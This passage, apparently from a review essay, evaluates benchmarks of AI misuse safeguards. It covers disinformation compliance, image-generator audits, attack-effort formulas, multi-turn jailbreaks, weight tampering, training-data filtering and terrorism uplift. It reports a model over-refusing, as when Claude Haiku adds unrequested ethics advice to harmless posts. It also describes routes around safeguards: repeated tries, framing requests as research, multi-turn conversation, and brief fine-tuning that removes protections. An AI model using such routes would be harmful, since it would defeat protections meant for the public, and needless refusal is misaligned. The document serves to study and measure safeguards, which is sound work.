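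| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 0.4 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32.6 | 61.7 | 5.7 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 17.3 | 63.8 | 18.9 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Closed | 27.0 | 65.7 | 7.3 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 15.0 | 66.5 | 18.5 | 91 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 24.3 | 66.6 | 9.1 | 96 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 13.1 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 99 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 14.9 | 78.3 | 6.8 | 97 |
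| Ministral 3B | Open | 0.2 | 87.9 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Ministral 8B | Open | 0.1 | 88.6 | 11.3 | 97 |
| Ministral 14B | Open | 0.1 | 90.7 | 9.2 | 96 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, like the Ministral models, produced a post every time, but it spread the claim less than half as often as Ministral 14B. It weakened the claim in 35.4 per cent of its responses and left it out in about another 20 per cent. Measuring only refusals would miss this safeguard. An image model with a safeguard in its weights does something similar when it returns a clothed figure instead of a nude. The measured protection depends on how the judge separates preserved claims from weakened ones, and the judge agreed with people less often on that distinction, in 84.6 per cent of cases.

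At the other end of the table, the Ministral models made many claims worse. They added invented details in more than 60 per cent of their responses, which the GPT-5.6 models almost never did.

On average, the open-weight models spread the claim in 71 per cent of responses and the closed models in 39 per cent. Most of that gap comes from two companies. Without Anthropic's three Claude models and Mistral's three Ministral models, the averages are 62 per cent for open-weight models and 55 per cent for closed ones. Kimi K3 spread fewer claims than any model from OpenAI or Google. Size makes little difference, since Mistral's smallest and largest models differ by less than three points.

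The Claude models' low compliance with disinformation requests partly reflects a general reluctance to write political posts. They complied with only 70 to 72 per cent of requests to post an uncontroversial fact, in Haiku's case often because it added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. This reluctance doesn't explain most of the low compliance, because the rate falls by about another 60 percentage points when the claim comes from a state campaign, compared with five points for Ministral 14B.

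Quelle and colleagues also tested the models on 50 well-documented claims that are critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18 per cent of these and 96 per cent of the harmless claims, while Kimi K3 complied with 24 and 88 per cent. The researchers conclude that political censorship accounts for part of the Chinese models' low compliance on the main test. That seems less certain, because Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media seldom criticise China. Censorship would affect the main test only if sensitive topics triggered it regardless of the post's stance on them.

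The China test revealed a problem with all the open-weight scores. The researchers reached every model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies that run the models. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests with a filter before the model could answer, which the researchers counted as refusals. Someone who runs Kimi K3 at home would not have that filter. Quelle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of filters from those of training, so the open-weight scores may overstate how safe the weights are on their own.

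### What triggers a refusal

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) found that four language models refused manipulative requests at almost the same rate whether the claim involved was true or false. The requests asked the models to deflect from a claim instead of answering it, for example by attacking the person who made it or by changing the subject. The 80 claims ranged from plain facts to plain falsehoods, including 20 of each. On average, the models refused 27.1 per cent of requests about true claims and 25.5 per cent of those about false ones. If models refused disinformation because it was false, they should refuse more often when a claim is false, though this test covered a related kind of manipulation.

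The wording around the request mattered far more. Kanke used seven framings, of which four show the pattern:

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 (% refused) | GPT-5.5 (% refused) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (% refused) | Grok 4.3 (% refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stated intent to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
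| Educational | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5 went from refusing all 80 claims to refusing none of them. Claude's refusal rate changed by 85 percentage points. The other two models' rates could hardly change because they almost never refused. One of those two, Grok, is proprietary, which is one more reason not to treat closed weights as a sign of stronger safeguards.

Some of this sensitivity to stated purpose is reasonable. A teacher who wants an example of a fallacy has a better claim to an answer than someone who says they intend to manipulate people, and a safeguard that ignored stated purpose would over-refuse. In 89 to 99 per cent of responses to the educational framing, the models named the fallacy they were using. However, a dishonest user won't admit to planning manipulation, so refusals that depend on such an admission mostly stop people who are testing the model. Kanke's two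 automatic judges agreed on refusals 98.9 per cent of the time, though nobody checked their labels against human ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 0.3 per cent of requests in *DeflectBench* but produced no post for a third of those in *InfoOps Bench*. The second figure may include requests blocked by filters. The tasks also differ, since a model can recognise a familiar propaganda claim more easily than it can object to a rhetorical trick. Running only one of these benchmarks would give a misleading idea of how often the model refuses.

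### Countries and languages

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, used only claims that fact-checkers had found false. They collected claims from eight parts of the world, turned them into 440 requests for news articles, and translated each request into eight languages. Native speakers then labelled 3,520 responses each from GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. When the request was in English and the claim came from the United States, Llama wrote 68 per cent of the requested articles. In Nepali it wrote more than 97 per cent, whatever region the claim came from. GPT-4o wrote 77 per cent of the requested articles about Cameroon when asked in English and all of them when asked in Urdu.

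For a larger experiment, the researchers replaced the names in the requests with people, cities and institutions from 195 countries. This gave 83,660 prompts per language, or 669,280 in all. They tested these only on Llama 3.3 70B because GPT-4o would have cost too much. In English, the model wrote roughly 65 to 66 per cent of the requested articles about Australia, the United States and Britain, but 82 to 83 per cent of those about Yemen, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Eswatini. Across countries, compliance correlated at −0.355 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Development therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the variation (r² = 0.126).

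One explanation is that developers train refusals mainly on English requests about Western subjects. Another is that the model has too little information about Eswatini to detect that a story is false. Substituting names can also make a false claim true or at least plausible. For example, several requests concern disease outbreaks that some countries really have had. The differences between languages are harder to explain this way, because the claim stays the same and only the language changes. Llama also judged its own responses in the larger experiment, with about 90 per cent accuracy on the human-labelled sample, and its errors may not be spread evenly over countries.

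External filters were no more consistent. Khan and colleagues ran three generations of Llama Guard on all the prompts. The first two flagged at most about a tenth of them in any language. The third, which has a category for defamation, flagged 42.6 per cent in English but only 9.1 per cent in Igbo. Many false claims fit none of its categories. An invented employment statistic, for instance, is neither defamatory nor about an election.

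### The ADL's test of open language models

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight language models with ten prompts, each repeated ten times. The prompts covered antisemitic falsehoods and dangerous information, such as how to obtain untraceable guns. The ADL's *The Safety Divide* reports that 14 per cent of responses to a request for Holocaust denial were harmful, compared with 68 per cent for the prompt about guns. Each topic had only one prompt, so the wording may account for much of the difference. None of the models refused a prompt built on an old conspiracy theory about Jews.

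The ADL combined three rates into a guardrail score. If R is the refusal rate, E the rate of "evasion" (harmful answers behind a disclaimer) and H the rate of harmful content, the score is

score = w_R · R + w_E · (1 − E) + (1 − w_R − w_E) · (1 − H)

where the weights w_R and w_E depend on the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 84 out of 100 and Google's Gemma-3 57. The formula rewards refusal for its own sake. A model that answers a loaded question with an accurate rebuttal has R, E and H all equal to zero, so it loses the whole of w_R, while a model that refuses everything gets full marks. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99 in just this way, and the ADL left it out of most of its results.

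The ADL got these rates largely by searching responses for key words, with some human review. Words such as "racist" counted as signs of harmful content, though they are just as likely to appear in a rebuttal. This may partly explain why GPT-5, which the ADL tested for comparison, had a rate of 26 per cent when the older GPT-4o had a rate of zero. GPT-5's training encourages it to give a safe partial answer where GPT-4o would have refused. The ADL calls the work an exploratory case study, and its ranking of models deserves less weight than the one in *InfoOps Bench*.

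A count of violations, even a perfect one, doesn't measure how much trouble each one causes. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write 5,880 misleading articles and rated how hard each would be for a fact-checker to deal with. Models that complied about equally often could differ markedly in these ratings. Checking an article with an AI agent cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it.

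### Audits of image generators

The best-known audits of fake news pictures have tested hosted services. In late 2025 NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, with 30 false claims that had recently spread online, five each on health, American politics, European politics, the Middle East, well-known brands and Russian influence operations. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) report in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that the model made a convincing picture for all 30 at the first attempt. By the formula given earlier for a run without a single event, a true refusal rate of up to 9.5 per cent is compatible with no refusals in 30 attempts. For three claims, the model added unrequested persuasive details, such as the face of a real news presenter.

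Two features of this audit limit how far its results apply to other models. NewsGuard chose claims that a picture could plausibly support, which is sensible but makes success more likely. Many of the pictures were also imitation news broadcasts with legible captions, which require a model that can draw text well. An older model might have refused just as rarely but produced nothing usable.

Hosted services differ widely in what they refuse. In February 2026 NewsGuard asked three of them for photographs of Epstein with each of five politicians. Grok Imagine, from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced convincing fakes, according to The Star's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images ‘in seconds’, study says* (2026). BSS's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* reports that Google's Gemini declined to show Donald Trump but made realistic pictures of the other four. Only ChatGPT refused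 all five requests, according to the German broadcaster DW. The test was small, with five requests per service, but the gap between refusing everything and refusing almost nothing is too wide to be chance.

Gemini's exception for Trump suggests that the safeguard reacted to a name rather than to the deception. Midjourney went further before the 2024 American election and blocked every request for a picture of Trump or Joe Biden. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it also blocks harmless cartoons and does not stop false pictures that show no famous people. Several of NewsGuard's claims could be illustrated without a politician, using only a company's logo or a ballot box.

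The Brennan Center's study, which ran from February to August 2026, comes closest to comparing text and pictures. The team first asked chatbots to draft 100 prompts for images that would support election conspiracy theories. Most chatbots refused because the result would spread disinformation, while Grok complied. The team then gave the prompts to image tools, and every tool produced at least a fair number of deceptive pictures. These results are weak evidence that language models refuse and image models don't, because the chatbots had to respond to an openly deceptive plan, whereas each image tool received a single description with no plan attached. This difference alone can change refusals completely, as Kanke's results show.

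In October the team repeated its tests on six image generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement at only one company. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots could not recognise AI-generated pictures, even their own.

Besides refusing requests, a company that hosts a model can change how its images look or withdraw the tool. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes giving some requested election images a stylised look, presumably so that they don't pass for photographs. In July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, people used it to fake scenes of real places, and Google removed it soon afterwards, according to the OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns*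 (2026).

### Do language models refuse where image models don't?

The closest direct comparison between open-weight image models and a hosted service tested hateful pictures of cartoon-like animals and other characters, not disinformation. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), two open-weight models, Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image-Turbo, returned a picture for every text-to-image request, and 98 to 99 per cent of these pictures were hateful. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned a picture for 66.6 per cent of requests, and all of those pictures were hateful, so it prevented violations only by refusing about a third of the requests. Seedream 5.0, which the paper groups separately from the open-weight models, also returned pictures for nearly all requests.

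Language models differ in whether they refuse to write disinformation. Kimi K3 produced no post for 47 per cent of the claims in *InfoOps Bench*, at least when someone else hosted it. The Ministral models produced a post for practically all of them, which makes them about as unguarded against this harm as an image generator without a filter. Llama 3.3 70B refused about a third of English requests for false articles about the United States and almost none in Nepali.

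Among hosted models, refusals seem to depend more on the developer than on the medium. xAI's text model almost never refused in *DeflectBench*, and its image generator complied with NewsGuard's requests. OpenAI's models reversed the usual expectation: ChatGPT refused to make the Epstein pictures, while the GPT-5.6 models wrote a post for nearly every propaganda claim and relied on watering it down. The requests were very different, and a fake photograph of a politician with a notorious criminal is a more obvious fraud than a slanted post. But the difference in refusals can't be a fixed property of text and pictures if its direction changes between companies.

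Open-weight image editors are the largest gap in this evidence. The text-to-image models that Hoag and colleagues tested seldom produced a recognisable celebrity from a description, but an editor starts from a photograph. In *AnimalFarm*, the open-weight editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 returned a picture for every request, and 87.6 per cent of its pictures were hateful. Asking such an editor to place photographed politicians in false scenes would show whether it complies as readily with requests for disinformation.

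## Measuring a safeguard by the effort needed to defeat it

Misusing a model takes a number of tries, some time, and perhaps the data and computing power to alter the weights. Testers can measure this effort for both language and image models. In the earlier example of the false news story, the two models were about equally easy to misuse, even though the language model refused 70 per cent of requests and the image model refused none. In ten tries, the language model wrote three stories and the image model produced two convincing photographs. At those rates, a user who keeps asking has a 95 per cent chance of getting a story within 9 tries and a convincing photograph within 14.

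### Tries and time

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition using a security game, a device from cryptography. The game is between a model's developer and an adversary who wants a prohibited picture. The adversary may first adapt the model, for example by training it further. They then choose a prompt and some starting noise, and the model generates a picture. The adversary wins if a judge finds that the picture shows what they wanted. The same game works for a language model, with text as the output.

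Let r be the probability of winning with one try. If the tries are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. An adversary who wants to succeed with probability α therefore needs the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

or, solved for n,

n ≥ ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r)

For α = 0.95 and r = 0.20, the right-hand side is 13.4, so the adversary needs 14 tries. For r = 0.02, it is 148.3, so the adversary needs 149. At ten seconds each, 14 tries take just over two minutes and 149 take about 25. Cutting the violation rate from 20 to 2 per cent would therefore delay a patient user by less than half an hour, even though it would look like a large improvement on a benchmark.

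The total time also includes any work on the model itself:

total time = t₁ + t₂ × n

Here t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, which is zero if the adversary uses it unmodified, and t₂ is the time needed to generate and check one output. A developer can decide how long an adversary should need, and Creţu and colleagues give 20 years as an example. At ten seconds per try, an adversary could make 63 million tries in that time, so r would have to be below about one in 21 million.

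No ordinary test could establish such a low rate. The formula for n is the one given earlier for a run of k tries without a violation, solved for the number of tries instead of the rate. A tester who sees no violation in 100 tries can therefore conclude only that an adversary probably needs at least 100. In general, testers can't show that a safeguard takes more effort to defeat than they put into testing it.

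An adversary will also choose the fastest method available. Suppose r is 0.02, but 16 minutes of further training would raise it to 0.20. Getting a violation from the model as it is takes about 25 minutes, while training it first takes a little over 18 minutes in total. If the developer then makes violations a thousand times rarer, getting one without further training takes 17 days, but training first still takes about 18 minutes if the training works as well as before. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that developers of open-weight models should aim to make t₁ very long, ideally as long as training a new model. A company that keeps its weights private can concentrate on raising n.

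The right measure also depends on the harm. One intimate picture is enough to hurt someone, so the time to the first success matters most. A propagandist may want a thousand articles, so the average effort per article matters more. Each article takes 1/r tries on average, which is 5 tries at r = 0.20 and 50 at r = 0.02. Spread over a thousand articles, the 16 minutes of training add about a second to each.

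Time is an imperfect unit for comparing effort across models. Ten seconds on a home computer costs much less than ten seconds on the machines that run the largest language models, so converting time into money would help. Effort also doesn't show why a model is hard to misuse, since a model that draws badly takes many tries even without a strong safeguard.

### When an average rate misleads

The formula for n assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that earlier failures don't affect later tries. A language model that always picks the most probable next token breaks the second assumption, because it gives the same answer every time. Most programs avoid this with a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures.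 The average success rate on a single try hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. A benchmark that reports only the average would miss this change, which affects how much a user gains by trying again.

Two models with the same average success rate can take different amounts of effort to defeat. Suppose a tester sends ten prompts to each model, and both have an average success rate of 10 per cent. In the first model, every prompt works a tenth of the time, so trying any one of them 29 times gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In the second, one prompt always works and the other nine never do, so repeating any of those nine is useless.

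Real requests lie between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. After many tries N per request, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is then approximately

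1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. In one simulation they set a to 0.4 and b to 4, which gives an average success rate of 9 per cent. If every request had exactly that rate, 32 tries each would be enough for 95 per cent of them to succeed. With the rates spread out, 32 tries are enough for only about 60 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 6,600. The easy requests succeed early and the stubborn ones remain.

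The model seems to work well in practice. From 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler baseline. They also found that rankings can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

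An averaged rate can make misuse look easier or harder than it is, depending on what the user wants. The simple formula tends to understate the effort for someone who needs one particular false story, since they can't swap it for an easier one. It overstates the effort if the user would accept any of a hundred stories, because they can look for a prompt that works and reuse it. The formula is most accurate for a user who picks a new prompt at random each time.

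Repetition can also uncover violations that a single try misses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Llama 2-7B refused or failed all 50 harmful requests when asked once, according to all three automatic judges. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, word for word, at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models at home. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success for all 50 requests. Another judge, a language model that also considered how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 25, or 50 per cent. One of the researchers read the answers and put the success rate at about 42 per cent.

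Some of these successes may be the judge's mistakes, which become more likely with more tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers has a 63 per cent chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. The human reading, though informal, makes it unlikely that such mistakes explain most of the 25. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so the result is better evidence about single-try tests than about current models. Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend that testers publish the success rate for different numbers of tries.

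### Filtering children out of the training data

Creţu and colleagues used their measure to test a safeguard that child-safety organisations recommend and that OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to adopt. Developers remove pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content, to prevent the model from combining the two. For their harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, the researchers removed children from the training data and left the glasses in.

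The researchers first compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94 per cent of the children, but also flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children. They used it to filter collections of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures. It found only 87 per cent of the children in the larger collection, leaving an estimated 519,000 pictures of children. They then trained image models with Stable Diffusion's design on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each collection, keeping everything else the same, even the order of the pictures. More than 1,100 people judged the results.

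After filtering, an adversary needed 12 tries for a 95 per cent chance of success with the model trained on the smaller collection, and 9 with the model trained on the larger one. When a language model improved the prompts, these numbers fell to 9 and 7. Twelve tries correspond to a success rate of about 23 per cent per picture. The adversary needed only a few tries fewer with the unfiltered models, so filtering delayed the adversary by perhaps a minute or two. Commercial models train on billions of pictures, so the same detector would leave many more pictures of children in their data and probably protect them less.

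Counting tries hides one effect of the filter. With filtering, the children in the successful pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without it. These pictures still count as successes because the subjects are under 18. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence should aim to make a model useless to offenders, but they acknowledge that nobody knows exactly which features offenders care about.

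Sixteen minutes of further training on one graphics card removed most of the remaining protection. Afterwards, the filtered model needed one more try than the unfiltered model for the smaller collection and no extra tries for the larger one. Filtering also made no detectable difference once the researchers adapted a model to draw one particular person, though with 30 pictures per model they could have missed a modest effect.

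A better detector would not solve this problem. To imitate perfect filtering, the researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was released, so the training data couldn't have contained it. They generated more than 100 pictures from its name and descriptions of it, and none showed the character. After further training, 85 to 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses. Perfect filtering may therefore protect well against prompts, but very little against someone who can change the weights.

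The paper concludes that current methods of filtering out images of children give open-weight models no protection. The experiments support this well for the filter tested, but they removed only one of the two ingredients, children. Black Forest Labs filtered out nudity, and a developer who removed both would leave an adversary with two things to restore. Glasses may also be easier to combine with a face than sexual content is with a body.

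### Conversations with language models

For a language model, a try can be a single prompt or a whole conversation. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study by Cisco, which sells security software, tested both on eight open-weight models. Each model first received 1,024 separate prompts designed to get past its safeguards. Then another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, held conversations with it that averaged 5 to 10 turns, adjusting its approach in response to the answers. The final column below, which is not from the study, uses the formula 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ to give the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries at the single-prompt rate.

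| Model | Single prompt (% successful) | Conversation (% successful) | Ten independent tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22 | 93 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 87 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13 | 86 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18 | 80 | 86 |
| Phi-4 | 6 | 54 | 48 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7 | 48 | 54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6 | 40 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15 | 26 | 81 |

Cisco reports that attacks succeed two to ten times as often in conversations as with single prompts, though its own figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4. Chang and colleagues conclude that the models can't maintain their safeguards over a long exchange. But a ten-turn conversation also gives the attacker ten chances, and for seven of the eight models, ten independent single-prompt tries would produce a success rate within 12 percentage points of the one Cisco measured for conversations.

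Conversation probably still helps an attacker. Ten turns is the top of Cisco's range, and with five tries the formula gives much lower rates than Cisco measured for those seven models. The single-prompt rates are also averages over many prompts, so repeating one prompt ten times would probably produce lower rates than those in the table. To show how much conversation helps, Cisco would have had to repeat single prompts as many times as its conversations had turns.

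Gemma is the clear exception. Chang and colleagues attribute this to Google's attention to safety. But this version has only one billion parameters, far fewer than the others, and it did slightly worse than average on single prompts. Its result may instead reflect trouble following long conversations.

GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted and judged the conversations, and Cisco's report gives no comparison with human labels. Cisco also sells the kind of protection that the report recommends. Even so, attacks succeeded with 13 per cent of single prompts on average and in 64 per cent of conversations, a large enough gap to suggest that a single-prompt test greatly understates what a persistent user can get from most of these models. Misinformation was among the categories with consistently high success rates.

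### Tampering as a test condition

Anyone with a model's weights can tamper with them instead of relying on prompts, so testing an open-weight model as released covers only one of the routes to a violation. Until recently, tampering results were hard to compare because each paper on tamper resistance used its own attacks, data and scores. According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers often report that their proposed defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

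TamperBench is software that subjects every language model to the same nine kinds of tampering and scores it with the same tests. Some kinds imitate a malicious user, while others imitate someone who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by training it for an innocent purpose. For each model and kind of tampering, the software tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful result, much as a determined user would.

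It rejects any result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, it could count tampering that ruins the model, leaving one that may comply with every request but be of little use to a criminal. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59 to 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

The measure of harm is StrongREJECT, an automatic score for answers to harmful requests:

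score = (1 − d) × (s + c − 2) / 8

If the model declines, d is 1 and the score is zero. Otherwise d is 0, and the score depends on how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each rated from 1 to 5. An answer rated 4 on both gets 0.75. As in *FORTRESS*, a model that complies but gives an empty answer scores close to zero.

The main results cover 21 open-weight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B with an added defence against tampering or other attacks. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the average score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's abilities. In smaller tests, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so their larger size did not protect them.

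A model's safety before tampering was a poor guide to its safety afterwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 as released, twice the score of the version without instruction training. After tampering, all the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. A determined abuser would therefore learn very little about which model to choose from a ranking of the models as released.

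The defences mostly failed. TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45 per cent for the ordinary version. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient marking scheme raised the score only to 24 per cent. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

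The 21 models are small by current standards, although the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls them leading. The evidence for large models comes from two models and one or two kinds of attack. TamperBench also concentrates on refusal-based defences, so its results are of little use for judging filtered training data. It includes no image models, and the results of Creţu and colleagues can't be used in their place because they measured tries instead of harm scores.

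TamperBench measures how harmful a model can become when the attacker has a generous budget, but not the least effort needed to make it harmful. A model that reaches 0.90 after five minutes of tampering gets the same score as one that takes five days. Testers could show the difference by publishing each model's worst score after ten minutes, an hour and a day of work on the same machine, and they could do the same for image models.

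### Does friction deter casual misuse?

A developer could reply that safeguards don't have to stop everyone. Many people who would misuse a model are merely curious or angry, and even a small obstacle may make them give up. The formula for repeated tries supports this. If r is 0.20, a user who gives up after three tries has a 49 per cent chance of success. If a safeguard lowers r to 0.02, the chance falls to 6 per cent. But a user willing to make 300 tries will almost always succeed in either case, so the safeguard's effectiveness depends on how persistent the user is.

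TamperBench provides some evidence of this for tampering. It tuned two defences against a weakened attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples. One defence lowered the harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82. The defences can also help people who train a model further without meaning harm. After such training, Llama 3 8B had an average harm score of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version with a defence called CRL.

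How much friction helps depends on who causes the harm. Creţu and colleagues reject the argument that it helps against child sexual abuse material, because offenders already break the law and use sophisticated tools to hide, they can share costs, and days of computing may seem less risky to them than obtaining material made by abusing a child. In AI Forensics' study, many of the people who used ordinary-looking web pages to request images of someone undressed were probably less determined, since they used whatever was easily available. A state propaganda campaign has the resources to tamper with a model once and then use it for years.

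One person can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, so that later users only need to download it. This appears to happen often, as Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models with disabled safeguards. Users can also choose a less guarded model, as may have happened when people kept using the older version of Stable Diffusion after 2.0 came out. A safeguard in one open-weight model therefore deters casual users only while the alternatives are harder to find or use.

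The same number of tries is also a bigger obstacle on a hosted service, where a user may lose their account after fifty refused requests, than at home, where the user can leave the computer running overnight.

A direct test of the friction argument would measure how many people give up after each failed try. AI Forensics came close with its mock image editors, but it didn't record who sent each request, so it can't tell how many people tried again.

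## Why safety and capability come apart

When a language model's safeguards are removed, it answers requests it used to refuse, but its knowledge of chemistry, for example, usually stays the same. A safety score therefore mixes several quantities that can change separately. Capability is what a model can do when it attempts a task. Willingness here means only the share of harmful requests that the model attempts to fulfil, so a model that refuses 70 per cent of them has a willingness of 0.3. Harm is the damage people do with the results.

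If w is the willingness and c the share of attempts that succeed, the violation rate is w × c. Harm depends on two more numbers:

harm = n × w × c × d

Here n is the number of harmful requests people send, and d is the average damage from one violation. For an image model without a filter, w is always 1. A benchmark can measure w and c, but n depends on how popular the model is and who uses it. Capability can raise d as well as c, since a more convincing forgery deceives more people.

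A test can measure a model's willingness almost separately from its capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives a language model a task and two tools that would each complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the model is not at fault, while simulated colleagues press for results. The forbidden tool needs no input, so using it takes almost no skill. But this setup measures behavior under pressure, and a model that avoids the forbidden tool may still comply with a malicious user.

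### The safety gap in Llama 3

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how capability and willingness change with a model's size. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards. They multiplied two scores:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

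Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. The questions are harmless, and the software checks which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, so a refusal can't lower the score. Compliance is the share of 283 openly harmful questions about biological weapons that the model answers. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance for a model without its safeguards, minus the same product for the original model.

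Accuracy rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful questions, which kept the product of accuracy and compliance below 0.05. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95 per cent but hardly changed accuracy. At 95 per cent compliance, the product would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. Removing safeguards raises the product more in larger models because they are more accurate. The Qwen 2.5 family showed the same pattern.

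The true difference in knowledge is probably larger than the difference between these figures, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. After correcting for guessing, the smallest model scores about 40 per cent and the largest about 80 per cent.

However, Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may overstate the danger at every model size, because picking the right option is easier than writing usable instructions. The product also leaves out any damage to the model's capability from removing the safeguards. Further training on harmful examples lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another method, which edits the weights to suppress refusals, caused no noticeable loss, but the researchers couldn't apply it to the largest model.

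They also conclude that refusal improves with size, because the product stayed roughly constant for the original models while accuracy rose. The evidence is thin. A fall in compliance from 5 to 3.2 per cent would offset the rise in accuracy, and that is a difference of five questions out of 283. Llama 3.3 70B, the second-largest model, also complied much more often than the others.

### Willingness to help terrorists

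Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, tested 27 language models, 23 of them open-weight, on requests for help with terrorism. Its director, Adam Hadley, describes the pilot in the July 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal. The requests covered 26 kinds of misuse, and each was a single question with no follow-up or attempt to get around safeguards. The testers worded each request three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim to be doing research.

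The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time. Nearly a third of all responses gave meaningful help, which Hadley calls uplift. That is about three-quarters of the responses that were not full refusals. The rest, roughly a tenth of all responses, offered little that a web search would not. To measure uplift, the testers had software search the web for the same request, collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and grade what the model added.

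Compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the stated purpose changed from harm to research. The models and the technical content of the request stayed the same, so the whole increase came from willingness. In Kanke's test of manipulative requests, compliance depended on the stated purpose in a similar way.

Refusal rates also varied by topic. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons or acquiring firearms. Two of the open-weight models were versions whose safety training other people had already removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

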